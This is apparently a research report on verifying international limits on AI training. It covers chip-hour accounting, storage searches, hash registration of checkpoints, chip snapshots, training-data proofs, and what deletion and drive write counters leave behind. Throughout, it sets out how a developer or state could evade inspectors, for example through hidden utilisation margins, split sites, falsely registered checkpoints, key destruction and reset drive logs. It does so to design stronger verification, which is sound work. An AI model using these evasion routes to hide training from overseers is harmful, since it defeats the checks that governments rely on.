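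Record-keeping with disclosure on request comes tenth of the 12 mechanisms for declared organisations, while embedding full-time auditors comes second. Scher thinks record-keeping would be easier to introduce than auditors, and probably more acceptable, but would give weaker evidence. That seems right, because the organisation writes the records and inspectors see only the parts they request. He suggests comparing the records with outputs that inspectors can verify, such as product releases. Inspectors could also compare them with stored models. He also mentions a signed ledger of an organisation's code, which resembles proposals to register every checkpoint in advance.

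Search warrants for files and computers are the fifth of the eight mechanisms for covert projects. Scher would probably put an international body in charge of them so that governments could not go easy on their own companies, perhaps with approval from a judge accepted by the host country. He also models them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state with no right of refusal, although no state has yet used this provision. Short notice would matter even more for storage than for chips, because a developer can erase a checkpoint much faster than it can move 16,000 accelerators.

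Two other mechanisms that Scher proposes could support a storage search with little change. For declared organisations, his first choice is an AI system that reads their code, experiment logs and research documents and reports only what bears on compliance. A similar system could look for large model files and report their sizes. He would also put monitoring software on researchers' work devices, including the kind companies already use to stop confidential files from leaving, which might detect someone copying a checkpoint. Scher does not suggest either use, and his paper does not discuss checkpoints, storage volume or backups.

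### Where chip monitoring falls short

Chip accounting is less exact than the formula suggests. Suppose inspectors assume 40% utilisation and the developer secretly reaches 44%. The declared work then needs only ten elevenths of the chip-hours inspectors allow for it. For a developer with 176,000 accelerators, that leaves 16,000 spare, enough for the example run. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume a high utilisation to prevent this. But if they assumed 44% and an honest developer reached only 40%, that developer could not account for an eleventh of its chip-hours. Detailed power measurements might narrow the gap. A stored checkpoint would also help, because its size does not depend on utilisation.

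Much of the monitoring technology is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that developers will be able to get around the chip features and external devices until much more research is done. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in related security features of its own and AMD's processors. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin much sooner, as could a storage search at a cooperative developer if the two sides agreed on how to protect the weights.

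The most serious gap is that inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and identified the facilities that house 15% of the total. Another 3.36 million chips belong to a mix of small known companies and unknown owners outside China, and the example run would need about 0.5% of those.

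Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power draw of 10,000 H100s. They would probably spot 16,000 H100s at a single site but might miss them if they were split evenly between two. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as violations require less computing, finding hidden chips will become unworkable before the other parts of enforcement do. Scher also considers secret data centres the hardest problem, partly because much research needs few chips.

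### Could a declared site reveal a secret one?

A storage search at a declared site could expose a secret one if the developer moved a model between them. Scher argues that secret sites are likely to be small, so violators would want to use the large monitored clusters too. They might develop a method in secret and then use it in a big declared run, so he would have inspectors review the code of declared runs for unfamiliar methods. A developer could move a checkpoint for the same reason, for example to continue training it on more chips or to serve more users than the secret site could.

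Inspectors who found such a checkpoint could check the declared site's chip-hours. If declared work accounted for nearly all of them, too few would remain to train the model, so it must have been trained elsewhere. Inspectors would need both the checkpoint and the chip records to conclude this.

However, a model from "somewhere else" might have an innocent origin, or the developer might have stolen it, so it need not have come from a secret data centre. Scher doubts that company security could keep out a well-resourced state. Lineage tests could identify a stolen model only if its owner helped with the comparison.

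Baker and colleagues suggest a related rule, that any model in large-scale use should have a declared training history. This rule would catch a secretly trained model once it was running at scale on monitored chips. A storage search could find the model earlier, or find one that the developer used only on a small scale at the declared site.

A careful developer would have little need to take the risk, since a site that could train the example model could also run it for the developer's own researchers. If the developer wanted the secret model to improve a declared one, it could have the secret model write training text and move only the text. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might encode forbidden weights in a harmless-looking output, so they would examine what happens inside a cluster as well as what comes out. A search at declared sites would probably catch hurried or badly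 coordinated violators more often than a disciplined state programme.

### Evidence that would decide between them

A side-by-side trial of chip and storage monitoring would be the most useful test. A cooperating developer could hide several training runs among months of ordinary work on a real cluster. One team of inspectors would get chip counts and power readings, another would get access to disks and backups, and neither would see the job records. The pilot programmes and adversarial testing that Baker and colleagues call for could include this trial.

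The trial's key result would be the number of hidden runs that only the storage team found. Suppose chip monitoring missed 20% of runs. If a storage search found half of those, the two together would miss 10%. But if every developer skilled enough to disguise its power use also removed the evidence from its disks, the two would still miss 20%, and the search would have added cost and intrusion without finding any more runs. The trial would therefore need some runs by people who knew a storage search was coming and some by people who did not.

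Two measurements would help even without a full trial. The first is how closely inspectors can estimate utilisation on real clusters. If they could estimate it to within 1%, a developer would need about 1.6 million accelerators to hide the example run within the error, and the case for searching storage at declared sites would be much weaker. The second is how many models on a large developer's disks have no matching run for innocent reasons. Inspectors could ask about each one if there were a few dozen, but a hidden model could go unnoticed for years among tens of thousands.

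## Why some proposals would register every checkpoint in advance

Unless a rule forbids it, a developer can legitimately delete a checkpoint before inspectors arrive. Some researchers would therefore require developers to keep certain checkpoints and register a fingerprint of each one with an outside body while training is still under way. Inspectors would then depend less on whatever happened to survive on the disks. The idea dates back to at least 2020, when *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* described a developer that saves checkpoints and hashes its training data so that a checker can later examine chosen stretches of the training.

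### How a commitment works

A commitment relies on a hash, the kind of fingerprint inspectors could also use to match a found model to a declared one. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to make two different files with the same hash.

Suppose a file contains only the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Its SHA-256 hash begins with d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end of the sentence, the hash begins with ef537f25, and the rest of it changes too. For the example run, registration would work like this:

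1. On day 30, the developer saves a 14 TB checkpoint, calculates its hash and sends only the hash to the registry.
2. The registry records the hash and the date.
3. The developer keeps the checkpoint.
4. A year later, inspectors ask for the day-30 checkpoint. A computer that both sides trust hashes the file and compares the result with the registry's record.

If the hashes match, the file is exactly the one that existed on day 30. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not how or why. It could come from one damaged bit on an old disk or from a completely different model.

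The developer can also register many checkpoints with a single hash by building a Merkle tree. It hashes the checkpoints' hashes together in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash is left. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, uses one tree for each pass through the training data. The developer would need only the file and about six other hashes from the tree to prove later that a particular file was among the example run's 60 daily checkpoints.

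### Snapshots taken by the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a design that keeps the developer from choosing what goes on record. Each chip's built-in software would pause at random moments and copy the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would store the copy, and its hash would stay on the chip or go to a server the inspectors trust. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

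Inspectors would later pick chips at random and read their hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to supply a training transcript, made up of the run's settings, its training data in order, and checkpoints from along the way. Repeating a whole run would take too much computing, so inspectors would choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat only the training between them. The result should be very close to the second checkpoint, but small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers would prevent an exact match. Shavit proposes doing this on a neutral cluster with no outside connection, so that inspectors would see only the hashes and the test result.

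The inspectors would not need to examine many chips. Suppose the example run used twice the computation that the agreement allowed, so every snapshot in its last 30 days came from a model already over the limit. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a rate that Shavit uses in his own estimates, 95% of the run's 16,000 chips would record at least one in that time. If the developer owned 176,000 chips in total, about 8.6% of them would hold such a snapshot. Checking 26 chips at random would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding one:

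1 − (1 − 0.086)²⁶ ≈ 0.90

The design needs chips that can run this software securely, and Shavit notes that many chips already sold cannot. An owner with unlimited physical access could also tamper with a chip, so inspectors would have to look for damage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that a related design could be built in the near term using existing commercial security features, but that a version able to withstand a determined adversary still needs research.

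### Testing whether the data produced the checkpoints

Shavit left open how inspectors would recognise a forged transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests of whether training on the stated data, in the stated order, could have produced a given series of checkpoints.

One proposed tool makes forgery harder by having the developer hash its whole dataset and use the result to generate both the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing a single bit of the data would give a completely different order, so a developer could not easily take a finished model and invent an innocent dataset that leads to it.

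Another tool uses the fact that a model briefly fits text better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this with a simple score:

memorisation = average error on text the model has not seen − error on the text being tested

The score for a text peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it, then fades. If a developer claims the model trained on a text just before checkpoint 9, inspectors can check whether the score peaks there. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. If something looks wrong, inspectors can repeat that part of the training.

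Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also tested public models with up to 1 billion parameters. In one simulated attack, they joined the first part of one run to the end of another, which could hide what the second model had learned before the join. The attack was detectable because the weights changed abruptly at the join and the model showed no memory of the text that supposedly came before it. Smoothing the join with made-up checkpoints also failed, because those checkpoints lacked the usual memorization peaks.

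Undeclared extra data was harder to catch. The memorisation test missed it because inspectors cannot test text they don't know about. Repeating the affected part of the training exposed the extra data, even when it was only 5% of that part's data. But inspectors would have to choose the right part to repeat, and Choi and colleagues say that modest additions in a few places would go undetected. The tests also do not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the training data does not exist in advance. Scher considers the methods promising but not ready for use.

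### What has replaced the 2023 results

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, report better results on the same problem. Their software records a fingerprint of the model and the data at every training step, then immediately repeats a random 1% of the steps to check them. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it almost always detected added, removed and swapped data in the amounts needed to corrupt a model deliberately. The 2023 method could not reliably detect added data. Detecting added data is the more important improvement for an agreement that limits training, because a developer would usually want to hide extra training.

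The largest model Liu and Sharma tested was only 1/500 the size of the example model. The practical version also depends on scrambled software that runs on the developer's own machines, and they assume the developer cannot forge or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for a researcher submitting a paper, but a government might well find a way around the scrambling. They describe a version with stronger cryptographic protection, but use the scrambled software because it is faster.

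Other recent work tests a registered model without revealing its weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then produces a mathematical proof of how the model performed. Producing the proof took 131 seconds for the parts of a 13-billion-parameter model that the method covers, and checking it took less than half a second. The proof does not cover the training steps, so it cannot show how the developer made the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers training by linking the hash before each step to the hash after it, but it works only for fine-tuning that changes a limited set of parameters.

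### What changes when registration is compulsory

Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, lists rules that rival governments might agree on. One would make developers commit every checkpoint, and the training data used between checkpoints, to at least one independent body. Another would require approval for every AI system before it is used, even inside the company that made it.

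A rule like the first would change what inspectors could conclude from the same discovery:

| What inspectors find | No duty to register or keep files | Duty to do both |
|---|---|---|
| A registered checkpoint that matches its hash | The file is unchanged | The file is unchanged |
| A registered checkpoint that is missing | Probably routine deletion | A breach |
| A registered checkpoint that does not match | Damage or substitution | A breach, unless the developer can show damage |
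| A model that nobody registered | A download, an old model or a hidden run | A breach, whoever trained it |
| No registration and no file | Nothing | Nothing |

Inspectors who found an unregistered model would no longer have to prove who trained it, because even a developer that had only downloaded it should have registered it on arrival. Scher makes a similar point about registering research plans in advance, saying that bypassing the process would itself be a flagrant violation. The rule would have to allow for carelessness, since employees at a large developer may download public models all the time. Inspectors could clear most of those quickly by checking them against a shared list of public models' hashes.

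Inspectors would also need to tolerate some missing files. Under Cankaya's draft, which relies mainly on recorded network traffic, a developer fails the check outright if it cannot produce a requested record or produces one that doesn't match. But he also warns that the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. If 1 in 1,000 stored checkpoints became unreadable before inspectors asked for it, a developer with 10,000 checkpoints would lose about ten. If the developer kept two copies of each, and the copies failed independently, it would expect to lose both copies of a checkpoint only once in a hundred such collections. Requiring a second copy would double the storage cost, but it would make disk failure a much less plausible explanation for a missing checkpoint.

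Registration could also reveal a problem sooner than a search would. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which national laws make AI developers produce tamper-evident records. He argues that detecting a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". With daily registration, inspectors could see that a declared run was growing too large and question it while there was still time to stop it.

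### Files that nobody registers

A commitment proves that a registered file is unchanged, but not that the developer registered every file. The developer in the example could register none of the hidden run's checkpoints, and the registry would look the same as if the run had never happened. Shavit concedes that voluntary disclosure likewise would not prove that a company hadn't also trained other models.

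Inspectors therefore need evidence from outside the registry that a file is missing from it. Shavit's chip snapshots could provide this, because the developer would have to find a transcript for each one. Cankaya would use network taps, devices that hash the traffic entering and leaving groups of servers. He says taps on the storage network could also capture checkpoints on their way to disk, but they would probably have to sample the traffic because there is so much of it. Without snapshots or taps, inspectors would mostly catch developers that made mistakes or whose employees reported them.

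A developer could also register the hidden model under a false description, for instance as a checkpoint from a declared run. The file would then match its registered hash. Inspectors could expose the lie by repeating the training that supposedly produced the file, but only if they chose to test it. Cankaya gives the standard formula for random checks, in which *p* is the share of false entries and *n* is the number of checks:

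chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.1% of the entries were false, about 2,300 random checks would give a 90% chance of finding a false one. But the developer needs only one false entry to hide a finished model, and in a registry of 10,000 checkpoints, 2,300 random checks would have only a 23% chance of including it. Inspectors would do better to start with the models the developer uses and check the training behind them.

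### The cost of keeping the files

Registering checkpoints costs very little compared with keeping them. If the example run saved a full checkpoint every half hour, it would produce 2,880 of them. Their hashes would fit in less than 100 kilobytes, but the checkpoints themselves would take up 40 PB, a sixth of the developer's storage. A practical rule might require developers to register every checkpoint and keep one a day:

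60 days × 14 TB = 840 TB

These 840 TB are 0.35% of the developer's 240 PB. They would fill 420 of the 2 TB drives that cost about $90 each in 2024, for a total of about $38,000. Data-centre storage costs more, but even at ten times the price, the total would be less than 0.1% of the $480 million cost of the accelerators. Keeping only the weights would take 120 TB. The weights are enough to identify the models and run the memorisation test, but not to repeat part of the training.

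The burden would be larger across all of a developer's work. Shavit would require transcripts for every training run that used an inspected chip, including small ones, because inspectors cannot tell from one slice of a model how large the run was. If a developer kept 176,000 accelerators busy all year with runs like the example, daily checkpoints would add 56 PB a year, equal to nearly a quarter of its storage, and it would probably have to buy more storage.

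Daily checkpoints are also so far apart that testing the training between them would take a lot of compute. Repeating one day's training would occupy 16,000 accelerators for a day, or a neutral cluster of 1,000 for 16 days. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer itself could repeat the chosen part, saving checkpoints more often, so that inspectors would have to repeat only a small piece of it.

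*SciCheck* reduces the storage instead. The scientist registers all the checkpoints from one pass through the data, and a random draw then selects which parts of the training the checker will test. The scientist keeps the files for those parts and deletes the rest. If the example developer did this weekly and kept one day's checkpoint from each draw, it would have nine checkpoints at the end of the run, or 126 TB, plus the weights from the end of each part to be tested. However, inspectors could not go back to the deleted files. Cankaya sees an advantage in keeping old records because a cheater cannot know what future software will be able to detect.

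The method Liu and Sharma propose checks training as it happens, so it doesn't need an archive of checkpoints. But it slowed training by up to 19% in their main tests. A slowdown that large would add 11 days and 4.4 million chip-hours to the example run, and the extra chip time would cost far more than the drives.

### Whether any law already requires it

The best-known AI laws in force in 2026 require developers to produce documents. The European Union's AI Act requires most companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including how they trained the model. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law appears to require developers to keep checkpoints. Other laws might, since rules on keeping records differ between countries and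 industries. For example, a company involved in a US lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, which could include a checkpoint.

Governments sometimes require organisations to keep raw data. Cankaya notes that US federal agencies once had to store complete copies of their network traffic for 72 hours to reach the highest level of a government logging standard. The White House budget office replaced that standard with a risk-based one in May 2026. A checkpoint rule would need a much longer retention period, because the developer would have to keep the files until inspectors had finished with them.

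## How long checkpoints stay on disk and what deletion leaves behind

If no rule requires a developer to keep its checkpoints, inspectors can find only the ones it has not yet deleted. By one common estimate, the example run would write 130 PB of checkpoints in 60 days but would never need more than about 42 TB on disk at once. How much inspectors would find depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints, where it stores them and how soon it deletes them.

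### What sets the checkpoint frequency

Saving a checkpoint takes training time, but saving less often means repeating more work after a failure. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that saving can take up to 12% of training time, or 43% in extreme cases, and that large runs can fail as often as every 45 minutes. Developers choose an interval between checkpoints that balances the time lost to saving against the time lost to repeated work.

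MLCommons estimated a suitable interval for its storage benchmark. It started from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,000 accelerators had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or 7.8 a day. It then applied a rule of thumb that a run should save about 20 times between failures, so that a failure costs at most about 5% of the progress made since the previous one:

419 ÷ 54 × 20 ≈ 155 checkpoints a day

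That is one checkpoint every 9.3 minutes. For 100,000 accelerators, the estimate is 967 a day, or one every 1.5 minutes. The MLCommons figures rise roughly in proportion to cluster size, with 6.25 times as many accelerators needing about 6.2 times as many checkpoints, although MLCommons describes the effect as exponential. A guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, also treats failures as proportional to cluster size. If a server fails once in 1,000 days on average, a cluster of 500 has a failure every two days.

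The 155 is a target derived from Meta's failures, and Meta may have saved more or less often than that. Engineers also use a formula that allows for how long each save holds up training. If a save stops the run for *s* seconds, the run saves every *T* seconds, and failures come every *M* seconds on average, then:

share of time lost ≈ *s* ÷ *T* + *T* ÷ 2*M*

The cost of saving is *s* ÷ *T*. The cost of repeating work is *T* ÷ 2*M*, because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when *T* = √(2*sM*). At Llama 3's failure rate, the example run would fail about every 3.1 hours, which gives these results:

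| Pause for each save | Best interval | Checkpoints a day |
|---|---|---|
| 269 seconds | 41 minutes | 35 |
| 30 seconds | 13.6 minutes | 106 |
| 14 seconds | 9.3 minutes | 155 |
| 1 second | 2.5 minutes | 579 |

The pauses of 269 and 30 seconds are real save times from before and after a software change, given in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the Ling Team's report on its trillion-parameter model Ling-1T. Saving fell from 2.43% of training time to 0.82%. Those percentages imply that the team also began to save more often, roughly every hour instead of every three. Software that saves faster therefore tends to increase the number of checkpoints.

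### How often developers save in practice

The most detailed public record is *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) by Lablup, a company that makes cluster-management software. It covers 55 days of training Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 480 GPUs. For most of that time, the run saved a checkpoint every 2.23 hours. It failed about every 56 hours, so it saved about 25 checkpoints between failures.

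Ling-1T's training run saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes, or 30 times a day. The team measured speed on 2,016 GPUs. If the whole run used that many, and its GPUs failed as often as Meta's, it saved about 31 checkpoints for every failure.

Both runs are fairly close to the rule of 20, but neither used close to 16,000 accelerators, so they are not evidence that a run of that size saves a checkpoint every nine minutes. Lockwood's study of commercial training implies more than 2,100 checkpoints per job. The example run would produce 9,300 checkpoints at the MLCommons rate and 1,800 at Ling-1T's.

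A developer could leave fewer checkpoints by saving less often, but on a large cluster this wastes a lot of time. According to the formula, the example run would lose about 13% of its time to repeated work if it saved every 48 minutes, compared with 2.5% if it saved every 9.3 minutes. The difference is about six days of a 60-day run. A commercial developer would care about that delay, but a government hiding a run might accept it.

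### Checkpoints that never reach a disk

Developers can avoid most of this lost computing time by making the frequent copies in memory. They have a strong incentive to do so on a big cluster. In an example from AWS, 4,000 accelerators stop for three minutes every half hour while a checkpoint is saved to storage, so the cluster loses 9,600 GPU-hours a day, a tenth of its capacity.

With asynchronous checkpointing, the accelerators pause only while they copy their slices of the checkpoint into the servers' memory. *DataStates-LLM* removes much of that pause too. The weights and optimizer state change only at the end of each training step, so the software can copy them while the accelerators are still computing the update.

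The copy in memory can also serve as a checkpoint by itself. If one accelerator crashes, the run can restart from the copies still in the servers' memory. If a whole machine fails, the run can use a second copy held in a neighbouring server. *TierCheck* uses local and neighbouring memory for small, frequent records of what has changed, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage in the background. The example in the AWS guide saves to memory or local drives every five minutes, to an intermediate level every 30 minutes and to durable storage every few hours.

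Servers have enough memory to hold these copies. With eight accelerators per server, the example run would use 2,000 servers, each holding 7 GB of a 14 TB checkpoint, or 14 GB if it also held a copy of a neighbour's share. The servers that Lablup monitored had about 2,200 GB of memory each. They also reused the same area of memory for every save, so each copy overwrote the previous one. Inspectors who examined such a server after a restart would find nothing left of these copies.

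If the example run sent a full checkpoint to durable storage every three hours, it would write 480 checkpoints totaling 6.7 PB, instead of 130 PB. Software can also write less each time. Sun and colleagues' program saves a layer of the model only after that layer has changed by more than a set amount, and they report that this cut the total size of the checkpoints by a factor of up to 22.6. They tested it on post-training, the shorter stage that refines an already trained model, so the saving for a full run may be much smaller.

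Some researchers want to eliminate recovery checkpoints. *All is Not Lost* (2025) presents a method that rebuilds a lost section of a model by averaging the sections on either side. It worked on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, on one server with eight GPUs. The example model is more than 600 times larger, and a failure of the whole cluster would leave no neighbouring sections to average. For now, a developer that wrote nothing to durable storage for 60 days would risk losing the entire run.

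### What is still there when inspectors arrive

A developer that saves checkpoints only to recover from failures can delete each one after saving a few newer ones. Training software commonly has a setting for how many to keep. If only the last three are kept, the example run has 42 TB on disk, 1/3,100 of the total it would write at 155 checkpoints a day.

Developers have reasons to keep more than three checkpoints. If checkpoints are taken nine minutes apart, the oldest of three is less than half an hour old, and restarting from it may not avoid a sudden rise in error like those that occurred while training the large language models PaLM and GLM-130B. Some developers also combine checkpoints. Meta, for instance, produced the final Llama 3 model by averaging several from the last part of the run.

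Solar Open's training run offers a rare view of how much checkpoint data a developer keeps. Lablup counted 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each, so the run wrote roughly 677 TB. Over the same period, stored data rose from 450 TB to 963 TB, and Lablup says accumulating checkpoints were the main cause. If they caused all of the growth, about three quarters of what the run wrote was still there at the end. This estimate would be wrong if the operators added or removed much other data. They also had little reason to delete checkpoints, because the storage was only 43% full by then.

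Open research projects keep intermediate checkpoints deliberately. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of language models for studying training, made them available so that other researchers could link each one to the exact data the model had seen by then. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models change during training, compares several such collections:

- Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each model. One comes from before training, ten from steps 1 to 512, and the rest from every 1,000 steps up to 143,000.
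- OLMo 2 begins before step 1,000 and has many of the same later steps as Pythia.
- Amber numbers its checkpoints from 0 to 359, so it has 360.
- TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes at step 5,000, after 10 billion tokens.
- SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens.

On SmolLM3's schedule, the example run would yield about one published checkpoint a day. These projects chose their schedules to help outside researchers, so they are a poor guide to what a secretive developer would keep. They may also have kept more checkpoints than they published.

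The volume left by the example run would vary enormously with the developer's choice:

| Full checkpoints kept | Number | Volume | Share of 240 PB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at 155 a day | 9,300 | 130 PB | 54% |
| All, at one every 48 minutes | 1,800 | 25 PB | 10.5% |
| As many as Amber | 360 | 5 PB | 2.1% |
| The last three | 3 | 42 TB | 0.02% |

If the developer kept only the last three checkpoints and deleted those when training ended, inspectors could find them only by visiting during the run. One visit a year, on a random date, would have a 16% chance of falling within a 60-day run. The developer would keep the final weights longer, but could store them elsewhere.

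### What deletion does to the data

Deleting a file usually removes only the reference to it. The storage system marks the space as free, but the contents stay on the drive until new data overwrites them. This is why specialists can often recover deleted photographs from a camera's memory card.

Recovering a deleted checkpoint from a large cluster would be much harder. The system cuts the file into small pieces and spreads them over many drives, and without the reference nobody knows which pieces belong together. Solid-state drives also clear freed space on their own, often soon after the deletion. A busy cluster reuses the space quickly. If the example developer had 40 PB free, the run's newer checkpoints could fill it in 18 days.

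A recovered piece might still be recognisable as part of a model, because most weights are small numbers of similar size, which gives them a different statistical pattern from text or video. But a piece of a declared model has the same pattern, and lineage tests need whole matrices. Inspectors would probably learn only that the drive had once held a model, which is expected at an AI company.

Overwriting a hard disk once with new data is generally enough to prevent recovery of the old contents. A solid-state drive has spare space that ordinary writing doesn't reach, so its owner has to use the drive's built-in erase command to be sure nothing is left.

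Encryption makes deletion faster still, whatever the size of the data. If the 14 TB checkpoint was encrypted from the start, destroying every copy of the key, which is typically 32 bytes long, makes the checkpoint unreadable at once. The encrypted data stays on the drive until the system reuses the space, so inspectors might still find a large block of unreadable data.

The US standards agency NIST's guidelines on erasing storage media, SP 800-88, last revised in September 2025, distinguish three levels of erasure. "Clear" protects against simple recovery methods, "purge" makes recovery infeasible even in a laboratory, and "destroy" also leaves the drive unusable. For encrypted data, destroying the key can count as a purge if the encryption is strong and no copy of the key survives. Thousands of organisations follow this guidance to protect personal and commercial data, so a developer that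 erased its drives thoroughly would be following good security practice.

Records of a deletion can outlast the data. Key-management software normally logs when a user destroys a key, and some services impose a delay during which the user can cancel. Amazon's delay is normally at least seven days, so inspectors who arrived at short notice might find a key still awaiting destruction. File systems, training programs and clean-up programs also write logs, and researchers' scripts may still name a checkpoint that no longer exists. The developer controls most of these records, but to hide the deletion it would have to find all of them and alter them consistently. Backups may also hold another copy of the deleted file.

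### Why routine clean-up is a good excuse

A large developer has to delete checkpoints. Suppose the example developer has 176,000 accelerators, enough for the hidden run and ten declared runs of the same size. If each declared run saved 155 checkpoints a day, the ten would write 1,300 PB in 60 days, more than five times the developer's total storage. Even if each saved only every 48 minutes, they would write 252 PB, which is still more than the developer can store.

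The absence of intermediate checkpoints is therefore almost no evidence of whether a run took place. Suppose inspectors put the chance of a hidden run at 10%. If there was a run, they expect a 99% chance of finding none of its intermediate checkpoints. If there wasn't, they expect a 95% chance of finding no unexplained checkpoints. When they find none and treat the absence as a sign of concealment, the chance of a hidden run rises only to 10.4%. The 99% and 95% figures are guesses, and slightly different ones would lower the chance instead.

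The pattern of deletions may be more informative. When each run keeps only its last three checkpoints, it deletes one about every nine minutes, so the ten declared runs delete 1,550 a day, and one more deletion would mean little. If someone deletes a large group of files by hand an hour after inspectors announce a visit, that is harder to explain as routine. A missing final model from a declared run is also harder to explain, because clean-up programs normally keep the newest checkpoint. Either could still be an employee's mistake, and a developer that prepared well would have finished deleting long before the announcement.

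If developers had to keep checkpoints, they would have no excuse for deleting ones they had registered. To detect an undeclared run, inspectors would still need evidence that survives deletion.

### Write counters

One candidate for evidence that remains after deletion is a drive's write counter, a running total of the data ever written to it. Manufacturers include it mainly because solid-state drives wear out with use. Deleting a file does not lower the total, and erasing the whole drive normally doesn't either.

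If all of the example run's checkpoints went to the shared storage, they would add about 2.2 PB a day to the counters:

155 × 14 TB = 2.17 PB, or 0.9% of 240 PB

This much writing would not wear out the drives early. Many data-centre models can take a full overwrite every day for five years, which is over 100 times as much. Inspectors would have to find the extra writing by comparing the drives' counters with what declared work explains. The ten declared runs would write 21.7 PB a day, so the hidden run would add 10%. If inspectors read every counter just before and just after the run, they would see a total of about 1,430 PB, of which the declared checkpoints would explain 1,300 PB. A single reading at the end would be far less useful, because on drives with three years of similar use, the hidden run would account for only about 0.5% of the total.

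A 10% excess is large enough to measure but easy to explain away. The developer could account for all of it by saying that its declared runs saved a checkpoint every 8.4 minutes instead of every 9.3. Inspectors could check this against the training logs, which usually record each save, but the developer also produces those logs. Training data, small experiments and temporary files also add to the total, and no large developer seems to publish how much data it writes in a day.

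Storage systems make the comparison harder because they write extra data to protect against drive failures. Some write three full copies, so the counters rise by 3 bytes for every byte saved. Others add only enough data to rebuild what a failed drive held, and write perhaps 1.3 bytes for every byte saved. An inspector who assumed 1.43 when the true figure was 1.3 would expect 10% too much writing, which is enough to hide the writes from the hidden run. The system also writes data when it rebuilds the contents of a failed drive or moves files to balance the load.

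Inspectors can't read the write counters on drives that have left the building. If the developer's 240 PB consisted of 60,000 drives of 4 TB, and 1% failed each year, about 100 would fail during the 60-day run, which would barely affect the counters' total. For missing drives to account for 130 PB of writing during the run, more than 5,000 would have to be gone. Inspectors who had recorded the serial numbers beforehand would notice this and could ask about it. But operators often shred old drives for security, and a planned replacement could remove thousands at once.

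If the hidden run saved a checkpoint to the shared storage only once every three hours, it would write 112 TB a day. That is 0.5% of what the ten declared runs write at the higher rate, too little for an inspector to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The small drives inside the accelerator servers might then be more revealing. If the run saved to them every five minutes, as in the AWS example, each of its 2,000 servers would write about 2 TB a day, or 120 TB by the end. The drives' counters would also rise in a regular pattern. In Lablup's measurements, 48 servers each sent about 26 GB to shared storage at every save, and the other 12 each sent about 2 GB. If 2,000 servers showed such a steady pattern and their job records listed no large run, that would need explaining. Nobody seems to have tested this method, and it would fail if the run kept its frequent copies in memory instead of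 on the drives.

### Whether inspectors could trust the counters

In January 2025 the German technology site heise online reported that dealers were selling used Seagate data-centre drives as new. Someone had reset the standard usage records, so the drives appeared almost unused. But Seagate's drives also keep a separate reliability log, called FARM, which had recorded tens of thousands of hours of running time on many of them. Seagate said it had not sold the drives to the dealers and began an investigation.

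The buyers checked hours of use rather than data written, but drives store both in the same set of records. A write counter is therefore not tamper-proof, particularly against an owner who keeps the drive for years and can afford expert help. The resellers were caught because they reset one log but not the other. A government hiding a training run would probably check for a second log, and not every manufacturer provides one.

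Tampering would still be risky for the developer. Unlike an unaltered write total that is 10% too high, a drive whose two logs disagree by years of use has very few possible explanations. Inspectors could reasonably treat the mismatch as deliberate concealment, even though it would not show what the drive had stored. They could also compare each drive with others bought at the same time, which should show similar wear if they did similar work.

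Records kept outside the drives would be a better check on the counters. Lablup found all 523 of Solar Open's checkpoints just by looking for moments when the servers together sent more than 20 GB a second to storage. The GPUs' activity dipped at the same moments. Deleting the checkpoints would not have changed those measurements, and five organisations, including the storage supplier VAST Data, shared the monitoring system. If a supplier holds its own copy of such data, a developer cannot erase it without the supplier's help. But Meta built the storage for Llama 3 on its own file system, and a developer that did the same might have no outside supplier with a record of what it wrote.

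## Whether storage growth and purchases would show a hidden run

If inspectors find no unexplained checkpoint, they could still check whether the developer's total storage has grown more than its declared work explains. The developer might accept this more readily than a search, because inspectors would not have to open any files. But the example run's daily checkpoints would take up only 0.35% of the developer's storage, and ordinary growth at a large AI company can't be predicted nearly that precisely. Drive purchases are even harder to link to a particular run, though they could occasionally point to a secret site.

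### The storage balance

For a storage balance, inspectors read the total amount of stored data twice and try to account for the change:

change in stored data = declared checkpoints kept + other new data − deletions + unexplained remainder

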